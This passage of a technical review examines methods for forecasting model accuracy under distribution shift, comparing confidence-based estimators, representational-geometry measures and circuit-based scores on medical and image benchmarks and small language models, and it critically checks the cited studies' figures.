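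| Shadow, healthy | 90 | 270 |
| No shadow, diseased | 80 | 10 |
| No shadow, healthy | 560 | 630 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 72% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 75% | 25% |

The hospital has the same 1,000 images in both cases, so the model's confidence, its agreement with other models, its representations and the projection norm would also be the same. More detailed measurements of the model's internals on these images couldn't distinguish the two cases either.

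An assumption about the shift can make a forecast possible. Importance weighting gives each labelled source example more or less weight according to how common similar inputs are in the target domain. Here it would combine the source accuracies of 75% with a shadow and 87.5% without, giving 0.36 × 75 + 0.64 × 87.5 = 83%. This is correct in the first case and 11 points too high in the second. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. If the hospital knew instead that only the disease's frequency had changed, it could infer the new frequency of 10% from the number of shadows and calculate an accuracy of 72%. To choose between the two forecasts, the hospital has to know which assumption holds.

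### Tests across hospitals and on large pre-trained models

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) used each of 12 measures, all calculated from the models' outputs, to rank 45 models on the tumour images from a new hospital. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for the learned threshold, 0.19 for average confidence and 0.77 for the nuclear norm, the best of the 12.

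The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, scaled to a maximum of 1. It is high when a model is confident and spreads its answers over all the classes. For 100 images and two classes, it is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and gives each class 50 times. It falls to 0.71 if the model is certain that all the images belong to one class, although average confidence is still 1. If every prediction is 50–50, it is 0.5.

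This helps when a shift makes a model confidently choose one class too often. But a model that rarely reports a rare disease may be right. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one. At the hospital where 4.3% of patients had a pleural effusion, that ratio was about 0.04. Average confidence and difference of confidence were less affected by such imbalance.

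The comparison also included CLIP, a foundation model that classifies an image by matching it with written class names. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the R² between the learned threshold's estimates and accuracy was 0.96 and 0.98 for two versions of CLIP. For ConvNeXt, a conventional classifier, the learned threshold's R² was only 0.41, while the nuclear norm's was 0.97. Confidence can therefore predict accuracy well for a foundation model, at least on photographs.

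In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested confidence methods on skin images from seven other collections, on heart, prostate and brain scans from other hospitals or scanners, and on artificially altered images. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several estimators.

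The table gives average errors in points. The classification rows combine the skin images with two sets of everyday photographs. Dice measures the overlap between the outline a model draws and the correct one.

| Quantity to forecast | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Share of true cases caught | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27.32 | 24.10 |
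| Dice, heart scans | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| Dice, prostate and brain scans | 16.13 | 7.74 |

An average error of 3 points in accuracy may be acceptable, but a clinic usually cares more about the second and third rows. With a typical error of 16 points, a model forecast to catch 80% of cases could easily catch only 64%. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of estimators for each task and quantity, and a new user would have to make that choice without labels from the new domain. They recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe, and have not yet tested MOVAL on modern foundation models.

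### Whether internal signals add anything

The best evidence that internals carry extra information comes from Yu and colleagues, who used each measure to predict error on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs and compared the mistakes. The mistakes of average confidence and the learned threshold had a correlation of 0.98, so the two methods are almost interchangeable. Projection norm's mistakes had correlations between −0.19 and 0.05 with those of the other methods. But averaging projection norm with the learned threshold raised R² only from 0.978 to 0.982, because R² was already so high that neither could improve much on the other.

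Forecasts based on outputs can also match this result if the outputs come from several models. In a similar test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, Baek and colleagues measured an R² of 0.974 for ALine-D, which uses such outputs, and 0.973 for projection norm.

The evidence for distances is mixed. In Deng and Zheng's study, the neural network that used feature statistics had a typical error of 1.5 points on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, compared with 18.1 for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7. On photographs, the threshold's error was 1.5 points and the network's was 3.0. The study predates the learned threshold, which would have been a fairer comparison.

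None of this shows a gain on hospital data. In their tests across hospitals, Baek, Deng and Li and their colleagues compared only methods based on outputs. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that a score based on circuits ranked models better than methods that use target data, but they tested it on pictures of everyday objects and pictures in different artistic styles.

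## Forecasts from the shape of representations on familiar data

Without data from the new domain, a forecast has to rely on the network and its source data. A measurement on source data has the same value for every target domain, so it can't show whether a model will do better in Hanoi than at Stanford. It could still help identify networks that do badly almost everywhere outside their source data, if such networks exist. Source accuracy often can't identify them, as D'Amour's 50 almost equally accurate networks showed.

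In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that can be computed from source data alone and that correlate with poor performance on new classes. They compare such warning signs to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone understood the biology behind the link.

### Classes as clouds of points

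An image's representation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Images of cats form one cloud of points and images of dogs another. The last layer of a classifier separates the clouds with flat boundaries.

The participation ratio measures how many directions a cloud spreads in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's *i*-th principal direction. A cloud with variances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 4. With variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 the ratio is 100/52, or 1.9, because one direction dominates.

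Neural collapse, the tight gathering of each class around its mean, also has a standard measure:

NC1 = (1/*C*) tr( Σ_W Σ_B† )

Here *C* is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks a pseudo-inverse that ignores directions in which the means barely differ. Lower values of NC1 mean more collapse. In model P from the H-score example, one class has values of 1 and 3 and the other has 5 and 7. The variance is 1 within classes and 4 between them, so NC1 is ½ × ¼, or 0.125. If the values were 1.9 and 2.1 for one class and 5.9 and 6.1 for the other, NC1 would be 0.00125.

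Chou and colleagues also use three measures that depend on how hard the clouds are to separate. Imagine replacing a representation with a smaller number of random weighted sums of its numbers. With many sums, a flat boundary can still separate the clouds, but with too few they run into each other. The critical number of neurons, *N*_crit, is the smallest number of sums that keeps the clouds separable at least half the time. It follows from three properties of the clouds:

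*N*_crit = *C* · *D* / ( Ψ · (1 + 1/*R*²) )

- *D*, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary. It gives most weight to the points that matter for placing a boundary.
- *R*, the effective radius, is the size of that variation relative to the clouds' centres. It falls when the centres move apart.
- Ψ, the effective utility, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently the network has compressed the clouds. Shrinking clouds that are already far apart makes *R* smaller without making them easier to separate, so Ψ falls. It approaches 0 as each cloud shrinks to a single point.

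For two classes with *D* = 10, *R* = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, *N*_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Lowering *D* to 8 reduces *N*_crit to about 9. A low dimension makes the source classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues argue that it is a bad sign for other classes.

### What too much compression would discard

They hypothesise that a network can specialise too far. To tell ten kinds of object apart, it needs only the features that distinguish those ten. If it represents all images of a class almost identically, it discards differences between them that it may need in a new domain.

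*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) describes the extreme case. A network learns to sort images of five kinds of animal and five kinds of object into two groups, animals and objects. If it represents every image in a group as the same point, it can still sort the groups perfectly. But a new classifier that uses these representations can name only one kind per point, so it is right at most 20% of the time on the original ten kinds.

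The researchers then ran a milder version of this test. They trained networks on two groups, saved copies at different stages of training and fine-tuned each copy on the original classes. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy, but they had also trained for longer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of collapse.

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, give a more natural example. A network can learn to tell stags from polar bears by whether the background is foliage or snow. It then confuses reindeer with grizzly bears when their backgrounds are similar, but a network that also encodes antlers and claws can tell them apart. The researchers fine-tuned six networks on 15 classes and checked how well images of five withheld classes formed separate clusters. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose during training, but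 the separation between the withheld classes often stopped improving, and in most networks it got worse at least once.

Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension and low utility as signs that a network uses few features, which would be consistent with relying on shortcuts. Their measures do not identify those features, and circuit researchers object that activations alone do not show how a network reaches an answer.

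### Networks trained on ten classes

To test the hypothesis, Chou and colleagues trained nine networks from five families on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the optimiser and the random seed, producing up to 96 versions of each network. Every version correctly classified more than 99% of its training images and 88% to 95% of the test images. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on new classes from CIFAR-100 and from a subset of ImageNet shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

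Versions with similar source accuracy differed widely on the new classes. Source accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active units, correlated only weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy. Participation ratio, effective dimension and utility correlated strongly and positively with it across network families, sizes and optimisers. The pattern was similar whether the researchers measured the clouds on training or test images. NC1 was less consistent, as was numerical rank, which counts the directions with more than a thousandth of the largest variance. Numerical rank predicted probe accuracy in most settings but failed in a few, such as one network trained with a standard optimiser.

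These results apply only to networks that have learned the source task well. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly, so a high dimension is weak evidence of good generalisation unless source accuracy is also good.

The results also did not hold for altered images of familiar classes. When the researchers added noise, fog or pixelation to CIFAR-10 photographs, source accuracy was the best predictor, though it did not work for every kind of corruption. A new hospital that looks for the same findings with a different scanner is closer to this case than to one with new classes, so the study gives little reason to prefer cloud measures there. The study also did not test cloud measures on the tumour images for which Miller and colleagues had found that source accuracy failed as a predictor.

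### Two sets of weights for each architecture

PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers many ImageNet networks with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights have higher ImageNet accuracy, usually because of better training methods, so someone who relies on the benchmark would choose v2. Chou and colleagues compared the two sets for 20 architectures.

They measured dimension and utility on 50 ImageNet images from each of two random classes, and repeated this 100 times with new pairs of classes. If one set of weights scored higher than another on both measures by more than the estimation error, they predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained linear probes for nine target datasets: pets, flowers, food, wild species, scenes, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

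The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while the paper gives 37.22% for choosing by source accuracy. The two figures appear to cover different sets of networks. At nine comparisons per architecture, 126 matches the 14 architectures with a prediction in the paper's table, although the text gives 15. The 37.22% matches 67 out of 180, which would cover all 20 architectures, and no whole number out of 126 gives that percentage.

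On the same 14 architectures, choosing by source accuracy would have been right only 32% of the time, so a like-for-like comparison favours the cloud measures even more. A rule that always chooses v1, without measuring anything, is much harder to beat, and it is a relevant baseline because the measures favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures. The first column of the table below adds up the results that Chou and colleagues report. The other two columns were counted from their published accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

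| Architectures | Dimension and utility | Always v1 | Always v2 (higher source accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 RegNets | 58 of 72 | 58 | 14 |
| 3 vision transformers | 12 of 27 | 12 | 14 |
| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 14 of 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Wide ResNet | 8 of 9 | 1 | 8 |
| All 14 | 92 of 126 (73%) | 85 (67%) | 40 (32%) |

One comparison was a tie. The measures beat the v1 rule by seven comparisons, all from one architecture, Wide ResNet. Like the fixed order that Singh and colleagues used, the v1 rule benefits from hindsight, so it is not a fair forecast. But there was already reason to expect it to work, because Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2018 that label smoothing and similar training choices make frozen representations less useful for new tasks, and Chou and colleagues list label smoothing among the typical changes behind v2 weights. The cloud measures may therefore mostly detect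 how a network was trained.

The 126 comparisons also provide less evidence than 126 independent ones would, because eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family. The measures were right 81% of the time on the RegNets and 44% of the time on the vision transformers.

Of the models in the study, the vision transformers come closest to a direct test of the hypothesis. Their v1 weights combine a frozen network, pre-trained on other images, with a new last layer for ImageNet. Their v2 weights come from fine-tuning that whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning reduced the effective dimension in all three transformers, with the largest drop in the table, from 9.6 to 6.5, in the middle-sized one. Yet the v2 weights were better than the v1 weights on five of the nine datasets for that transformer, and on seven for the largest.

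Results also varied by dataset. The predictions were right for all 14 architectures on food and for 11 on skin lesions, but for only four on pets. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so specialising in ImageNet probably helps with pets. A forecast based on source data alone is the same for every dataset, so it can't account for this.

When the measures predicted correctly, the benefit could be large. The v1 RegNets were two to three points less accurate than the v2 versions on ImageNet, but 12 to 17 points more accurate on aircraft. Simpler measures could have provided much of this benefit. When Chou and colleagues repeated the test with participation ratio, NC1, numerical rank, within-class distance and pairs of measures, the predictions were correct 62% to 76% of the time. Each measure makes a prediction only when the difference is clear, so these figures may not all cover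 the same architectures.

When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers on flowers or cars, the v1 and v2 versions ended with similar performance, although the v1 versions sometimes learned faster at first. The forecast therefore matters most to users who keep the network frozen, for example to save computing time.

### When compact clouds are a good sign

Other researchers have found that collapse helps. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, showed in theory and experiments that collapse can carry over from the training classes to new ones. Examples of each new class then also form a tight cloud, so a classifier can learn the class from only a few.

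The number of source classes explains part of the conflict. According to *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, the theoretical result requires many source classes with many examples of each. Features that separate a thousand classes will probably separate some others too, but features that only separate animals from objects may not. But the number of classes can't explain the results on PyTorch weights, because those weights were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with an average of more than 1,000 training images each.

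The meaning of a tight cloud also depends on which images form it. Hui and colleagues trained a network on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the number of training images grew, their clouds became looser and those of the test images became tighter. Tight clouds of training images show that the network has fitted those images. Transferability scores such as NCTI reward tight, well-separated clouds of target images, which makes sense because such clouds show that the network can already tell the target classes apart.

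Compactness can also help when the classes stay the same. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) linked each CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbours of the same class and measured the complexity of the resulting graph for copies of a ResNet-18 saved at different stages of training. Copies with simpler graphs tended to be more accurate on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 (the rank correlation between complexity and accuracy was −0.88). This agrees with Chou's results on corrupted images, where classification still depends on the features that separate the source classes.

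But that correlation is weak evidence for the method. Networks usually improve at almost everything as they train, and Hazratian and Zia did not report how well source accuracy alone would have ranked the copies. The average length of the representations did slightly better than their measure, with a correlation of −0.91. In their main test of choosing a copy, the measure picked the last one, which was also the best, so keeping the final network would have worked equally well.

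Some of the disagreement is over terminology. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports that effective dimension strongly predicts the accuracy of 52 ImageNet classifiers, both on ImageNet and after transfer to CIFAR-10. But this measure uses no labels, so it describes all the images together rather than each class separately. It can be high because the classes lie in many different directions, even if the images within each class are tightly clustered.

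### Language models

Chou and colleagues leave language models to future work. To apply their measures, a researcher would first have to choose the classes, because a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of possibilities. Most existing tests measure the dimension of the representations as a whole.

Several of these tests associate low dimension with good performance. *Less is More* (2025) measures local dimension, the number of directions in which representations vary around a given token. It reports that a sustained fall in the average local dimension during training predicts better generalisation, while a rise often accompanies overfitting. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), better-performing Llama models had a lower dimension in the last layer, but the researchers call this only a weak proxy. Yadav found that,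 across 15 language models, the quality of representations of news articles correlated at 0.69 with compression but only 0.07 with model size. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the effective rank of representations through training. Effective rank is another count of directions:

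effective rank = exp( −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ )

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction *i*. Four equal shares give a value of 4. After an initial fall, the rank rose while the models memorised short phrases, then fell as they got better at using longer contexts.

The team also fine-tuned copies of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, saved at different stages of pre-training. Later copies had a higher rank. After fine-tuning on one set of dialogues, they did better on similar dialogues but the same or worse on a different set of instructions. Higher rank was thus associated with poorer robustness, the opposite of the result for new image classes. As in Hui's experiment, the length of training changed along with rank, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

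Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows a problem with any measure based on variance. Pythia-1B, a small language model, answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly. It still answered 85% correctly after they removed the ten directions with the most variance from its representations, but only 23%, about the same as guessing, when they kept only those ten. The features needed for the task were therefore spread over directions with less variance, which have little influence on the participation ratio. A model could lose such features without much change in the measured shape of its representations.

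In the largest controlled test, source performance predicted performance in a new domain better than the shape of the representations did. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with up to 75 million parameters, varying their size, training data and settings. They mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last representation into a score for each possible next token.

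On unfamiliar text, including computer code, a model's loss (its prediction error) rose almost linearly with its loss on familiar text. Effective rank had no consistent relation to loss on unfamiliar text. Models of the same size with nearly the same loss on familiar text had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither effective rank nor loss on familiar text reliably predicted performance. Last-layer representations varied less between models and did not explain the differences in performance either.

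Training settings had a clearer effect on the rank. Larger batches (more text per training step) consistently raised it, but very large batches did not make the models better. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the smallest models did best with weak decay. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that such measures should be compared only between models trained in the same way. PyTorch's v1 and v2 weights were trained in different ways, as were most of the models on a buyer's shortlist.

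## Forecasts from circuits and attention patterns

Two networks can give the same answers on familiar X-rays even if one relies on lung tissue and the other on a shortcut such as a hospital's metal token. Tracing each network's circuit, the internal parts it uses to reach an answer, might reveal the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, says that features describe a representation in isolation, while many behaviours depend on components in several layers working together.

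### How researchers extract a circuit

Researchers find out which parts of a network matter by switching them off. Banerjee and colleagues do this separately for each class. For the class "dog", the steps are:

1. Run the network on pictures of dogs and record its average score for "dog".
2. Set the output of one unit to zero, run the same pictures again and record the change in the score. A unit is a neuron or, in a transformer, an attention head, which controls how much each position in the input draws on other positions.
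3. Repeat this for the other units and keep those with the largest effects in each layer.
4. Switch off each of these units again and measure how much the kept units in the next layer change. If the change is above a small threshold, draw an arrow from the first unit to the second.

Suppose the average score is 0.80. Switching off unit A lowers it to 0.50, while switching off unit B lowers it only to 0.79, so the circuit includes A but not B. The circuit also includes unit C, which is in the next layer. If switching off A lowers C's output from 2.0 to 0.5, the circuit has an arrow from A to C with a weight of 1.5.

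Other methods start from the connections. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) extracts a sparse set of connections for each class in a vision transformer and uses it to steer the model's output. A circuit depends on the inputs used to extract it. *EXP-CAM* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks often used the same components for different inputs but connected them differently.

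### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a task on which a model's accuracy on familiar data cannot forecast its behaviour on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under a nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

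| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | familiar |
| `()))` | false | false | familiar |
| `())(` | true | false | new |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 followed the counting rule every time, three followed the nesting rule every time, and the rest were less consistent. Eighteen of them judged the new strings almost entirely by the first bracket. They had not done this on familiar strings, where it would have misjudged half of the false ones.

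To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention weights on familiar strings. A position violates the nesting rule if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head that gives those two positions a weight of 0.4 each, and the first two 0.1 each, separates violations from other positions. They looked for heads that made this separation, by giving violations either more or less weight, in at least 80% of the strings containing both kinds of position.

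Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% labelled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. The forecast missed 32% of the models that did so. One-layer models never had such a head and never learned the nesting rule.

The number of layers in a model and the strength of its weight decay strongly affect which rule it learns, so a forecaster who knows these settings has another source of information. The table compares the AUROC of three forecasts for randomly withheld models and for models whose combination of layer count and weight decay was absent from the forecaster's training data.

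| Forecast based on | Random models | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Forecasts from training settings were the best when fitted on similar models, and almost useless otherwise. Forecasts from the attention statistics, such as the largest weight in a head, worked without knowledge of the nesting rule, but fitting them still required other models whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

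A second experiment is closer to the problem D'Amour and colleagues raised, in which networks differed only in their random seed. Li and colleagues analysed 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Each model had about 19 million parameters and the same training settings. Two rules fit the training sentences: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary there. For "The dog that can bark will run", the first rule moves "can" and the second moves "will".

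A head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted the second rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 models had such a head, about 53 of the 79 must have followed the second rule. The forecast based on the head was therefore right 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the 67% achieved by predicting the second rule for every model. The AUROC was also 0.76, so the head carried some information that the training settings could not.

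### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

A head can predict that a model will follow the nesting rule without helping the model apply it. To test whether the heads in the bracket models helped, Li and colleagues forced them to give equal weight to all earlier positions. In models with heads that always favoured violations, accuracy on the new strings fell, as expected if the heads help apply the rule. Other heads favoured violations only when the string ended in one. These were also associated with the nesting rule, but removing their attention patterns made the models follow the rule more often. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

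The researchers suggest the heads that hindered the rule may be side effects of learning it, or may malfunction on new data. Either way, a head can help forecast a model's behavior without causing it, so strengthening every predictive head could make the model worse.

The same experiment raises a problem for circuits extracted from source data. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in cases where it greatly changed the results on new ones. The two effects correlated at just 0.24. The models may have had backup routes that worked only on familiar strings. A component that seems unimportant when researchers remove it and test the model on source data may therefore be essential in the target domain.

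### Measuring circuits on unlabelled target data

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) extract a model's circuits using unlabelled images from the new domain itself. They propose one measure for choosing a vision transformer before deployment and another for monitoring it afterwards. Both start by estimating how much the model's output would change if each connection carried only its average signal.

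The first measure, Dependency Depth Bias, compares the influence of deep layers with that of shallow ones. Paper Notes' *Inside-Out*, an online summary of the study, gives the formula as:

DDB = log( total weight of deep connections / total weight of shallow connections )

The main version counts only connections that lead to the output. If those from deep layers have a total weight of 6 and those from shallow layers a total of 2, the score is log(6/2), or about 1.10. If the totals are equal, the score is 0. A higher score should mean better performance in the new domain, because deep layers tend to encode abstract properties such as an object's shape, while shallow layers tend to encode details such as texture that vary more between domains.

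The researchers tested this on three datasets. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Camelyon17 is the set of tumour images on which Miller and colleagues found that source accuracy failed as a forecast. The table shows rank correlations with performance in the target domain. The first two rows average the results for 12 source–target pairs in the supplement to *Inside-Out*.

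| Dataset | Dependency Depth Bias | Source accuracy | Learned confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Camelyon17, first new hospital | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Camelyon17, second new hospital | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Peng and colleagues report an average gain of 13.4% over earlier measures. According to the figures in Paper Notes, this is a difference of 0.134 between the new measure's score of 0.766 and source accuracy's score of 0.632. Each score is the average of R², Spearman's ρ and Kendall's tau. On Camelyon17, the new measure clearly beat source accuracy at both hospitals. It did better than the learned confidence threshold, which needs no circuit, at one hospital and slightly worse at the other. On the same three-part score, it beat the threshold by only about 0.02 on average.

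Two features of the test probably make the measure look better than it is. The researchers found the contrast between deep and shallow layers by analysing the same tasks they then tested it on. The candidates also included both models trained from random weights, which averaged 20% accuracy on new PACS styles, and models that started from CLIP, which averaged about 70%. Telling these two groups apart is easier than choosing between several good pre-trained models.

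The second measure, the Circuit Shift Score, tracks one model after deployment. It compares the model's circuit for source data with its circuit for new images. The best version ranks all the connections by weight for each set of images and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A low correlation suggests that the model is working very differently on the new images.

This measure's reported average gain of 34.1% is again a difference between scores (0.811 against 0.470 for the learned threshold). The gain varies widely between datasets. On 34 groups of Camelyon17 images, each from one tissue slide, the new measure's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.27 for the best earlier measure. On altered versions of ImageNet, the new measure and the learned threshold both had a rank correlation of 0.96.

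Like other forecasts from unlabelled data, neither measure can detect a change in the meaning of the labels.

### Comparing circuits between source domains

Banerjee and colleagues avoid target data altogether. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) checks whether a network uses similar circuits for the same class in different domains, and different circuits for different classes. They compare two circuits by counting the small branching patterns of units and arrows that both contain, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Then:

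CAS = average similarity between circuits for the same class − average similarity between circuits for different classes

Take a network with two classes, dogs and horses, and compare its circuits for photographs with its circuits for paintings.

| Case | Dog–dog | Horse–horse | Dog–horse | Horse–dog | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable circuits | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Circuits change with the style | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
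| Classes share circuits | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

The last two networks get the same score for different reasons. The individual similarities show which problem each network has and, with more classes, which classes the problem affects.

The researchers trained 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. In each test on PACS, they trained on three styles and withheld the fourth. CAS had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the withheld style, compared with 0.73 for source accuracy and 0.58 for CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are. On two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for CAS, and 0.68 and 0.62 for source accuracy.

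The practical gain over source accuracy was smaller than these correlations suggest. With cartoons as the new style, a user would have had to test the top five networks ranked by CAS to include the best one, compared with the top seven ranked by source accuracy.

The circuits all came from the three training styles, and the score is the average over pairs of them. The method therefore works without target data, as Banerjee and colleagues state, but it needs labelled images from several source domains. With only one, it cannot make comparisons across domains, and its rank correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52. It would be of limited use to a hospital whose supplier trained a model at a single site.

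The method also requires training on the source domains, although the researchers describe it as a forecast from weights alone. They insert small modules into a frozen pre-trained network, train the modules and build the circuits mainly from the modules' neurons. The resulting score describes the modified network, which may behave differently from the product a hospital plans to buy.

Some details of the evaluation are unclear. According to the main text, the researchers measured each network's accuracy on the withheld style, but according to a footnote, the true accuracies came from DomainBed, a public repository. If so, they would belong to different networks from the ones whose circuits the researchers extracted. The researchers also describe CKA in two different ways, as computed on numerical summaries of the circuits and as computed on ordinary representations.

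### A guarantee that assumes the main link

Banerjee and colleagues prove that ranking networks by CAS becomes more reliable as the number of sampled domains grows. For two networks, let *m* be the difference between their true average scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across domains. With *M* domains, the chance of putting the two in the wrong order is at most:

σ² / (*Mm*²)

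If σ and *m* are equal, the limit is one in three with three domains and one in ten with ten.

The guarantee applies to the order by CAS, not the order by accuracy. To connect the two, the researchers assume that a network with higher average accuracy across domains always has a higher average CAS. They support this with the measured correlations and an argument about networks that are perfectly accurate in every domain, but they do not prove it for imperfect networks. The guarantee therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that circuits predict accuracy. It also treats domains as random draws from one population, but a new hospital may differ from the source hospitals in ways that they do not differ from each other.

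Studies of language models give some support to the broader idea that models with consistent circuits tend to generalise better. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines stability as applying the same circuit across different inputs, and links it to several aspects of generalisation in three case studies. *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) measured how consistently a transformer's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. Across four transformer designs and two language benchmarks, this consistency correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts.

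### Whether activations are enough

One argument for using circuits is that simpler measurements must fail. Banerjee and colleagues argue that two networks can produce the same representations on source data by different internal routes. A measure that uses only those representations would then give both networks the same value, even if a new domain disrupts just one of the routes. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that studies of data, representations or outputs reveal little about how a model's decision process changes between training and test data.

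The argument is correct, but the proof defines a robust network as one whose circuits stay similar across domains. It therefore shows that representations on source data can fail to reveal a change of circuit. It does not show that they cannot predict accuracy. It also proves only that such pairs of networks exist. How often ordinary training produces them is an empirical question.

Chou and colleagues contrast their system-level measurements with reverse-engineering a network from its parts. Their measures, such as effective dimension, predicted performance on new classes but not on altered images of familiar ones. PACS is an example of the second case, since its classes stay the same and only the style changes.

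Neither side has tested its own method against the other's. CKA compares the representations of two sets of images, whereas Chou's measures describe how each class spreads within one set, so a poor result for CKA is weak evidence against them. The supplement to *Inside-Out* includes a somewhat closer comparison with RankMe, which estimates how many directions a model's representations use. RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy on PACS ranged from −0.45 to 0.82 depending on the pair of styles, while Dependency Depth Bias stayed between 0.86 and 0.94. Unlike Chou's measures, however, RankMe pools all the images instead of treating each class separately.

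The bracket experiment weakens the strong form of the claim for circuits. Li's attention statistics were measured on familiar data without switching off any components, yet they predicted behaviour on new data. However, attention weights do show how a transformer moves information between positions, which is part of the computation that a last-layer representation leaves out.

### Cost and sensitivity to the method

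Finding circuits takes much more computation than calculating confidence scores. For a standard vision transformer, Peng's team needed about 1,585 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 images, compared with 123 for an ordinary run. A simpler extraction method was about five times faster. Banerjee's procedure needs about 6,200 runs to find the circuit for one class in a ResNet-50. Seven classes in three source domains would take about 130,000 runs for each candidate model, although testing a random sample of the units would reduce that number.

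Different extraction methods also return different circuits. Peng and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet by keeping only part of each circuit and measuring how far the output departed from the full model's. The most faithful method scored 0.10 and the least faithful 0.59. They chose a method that scored 0.33 because the most faithful one was too slow for large studies.

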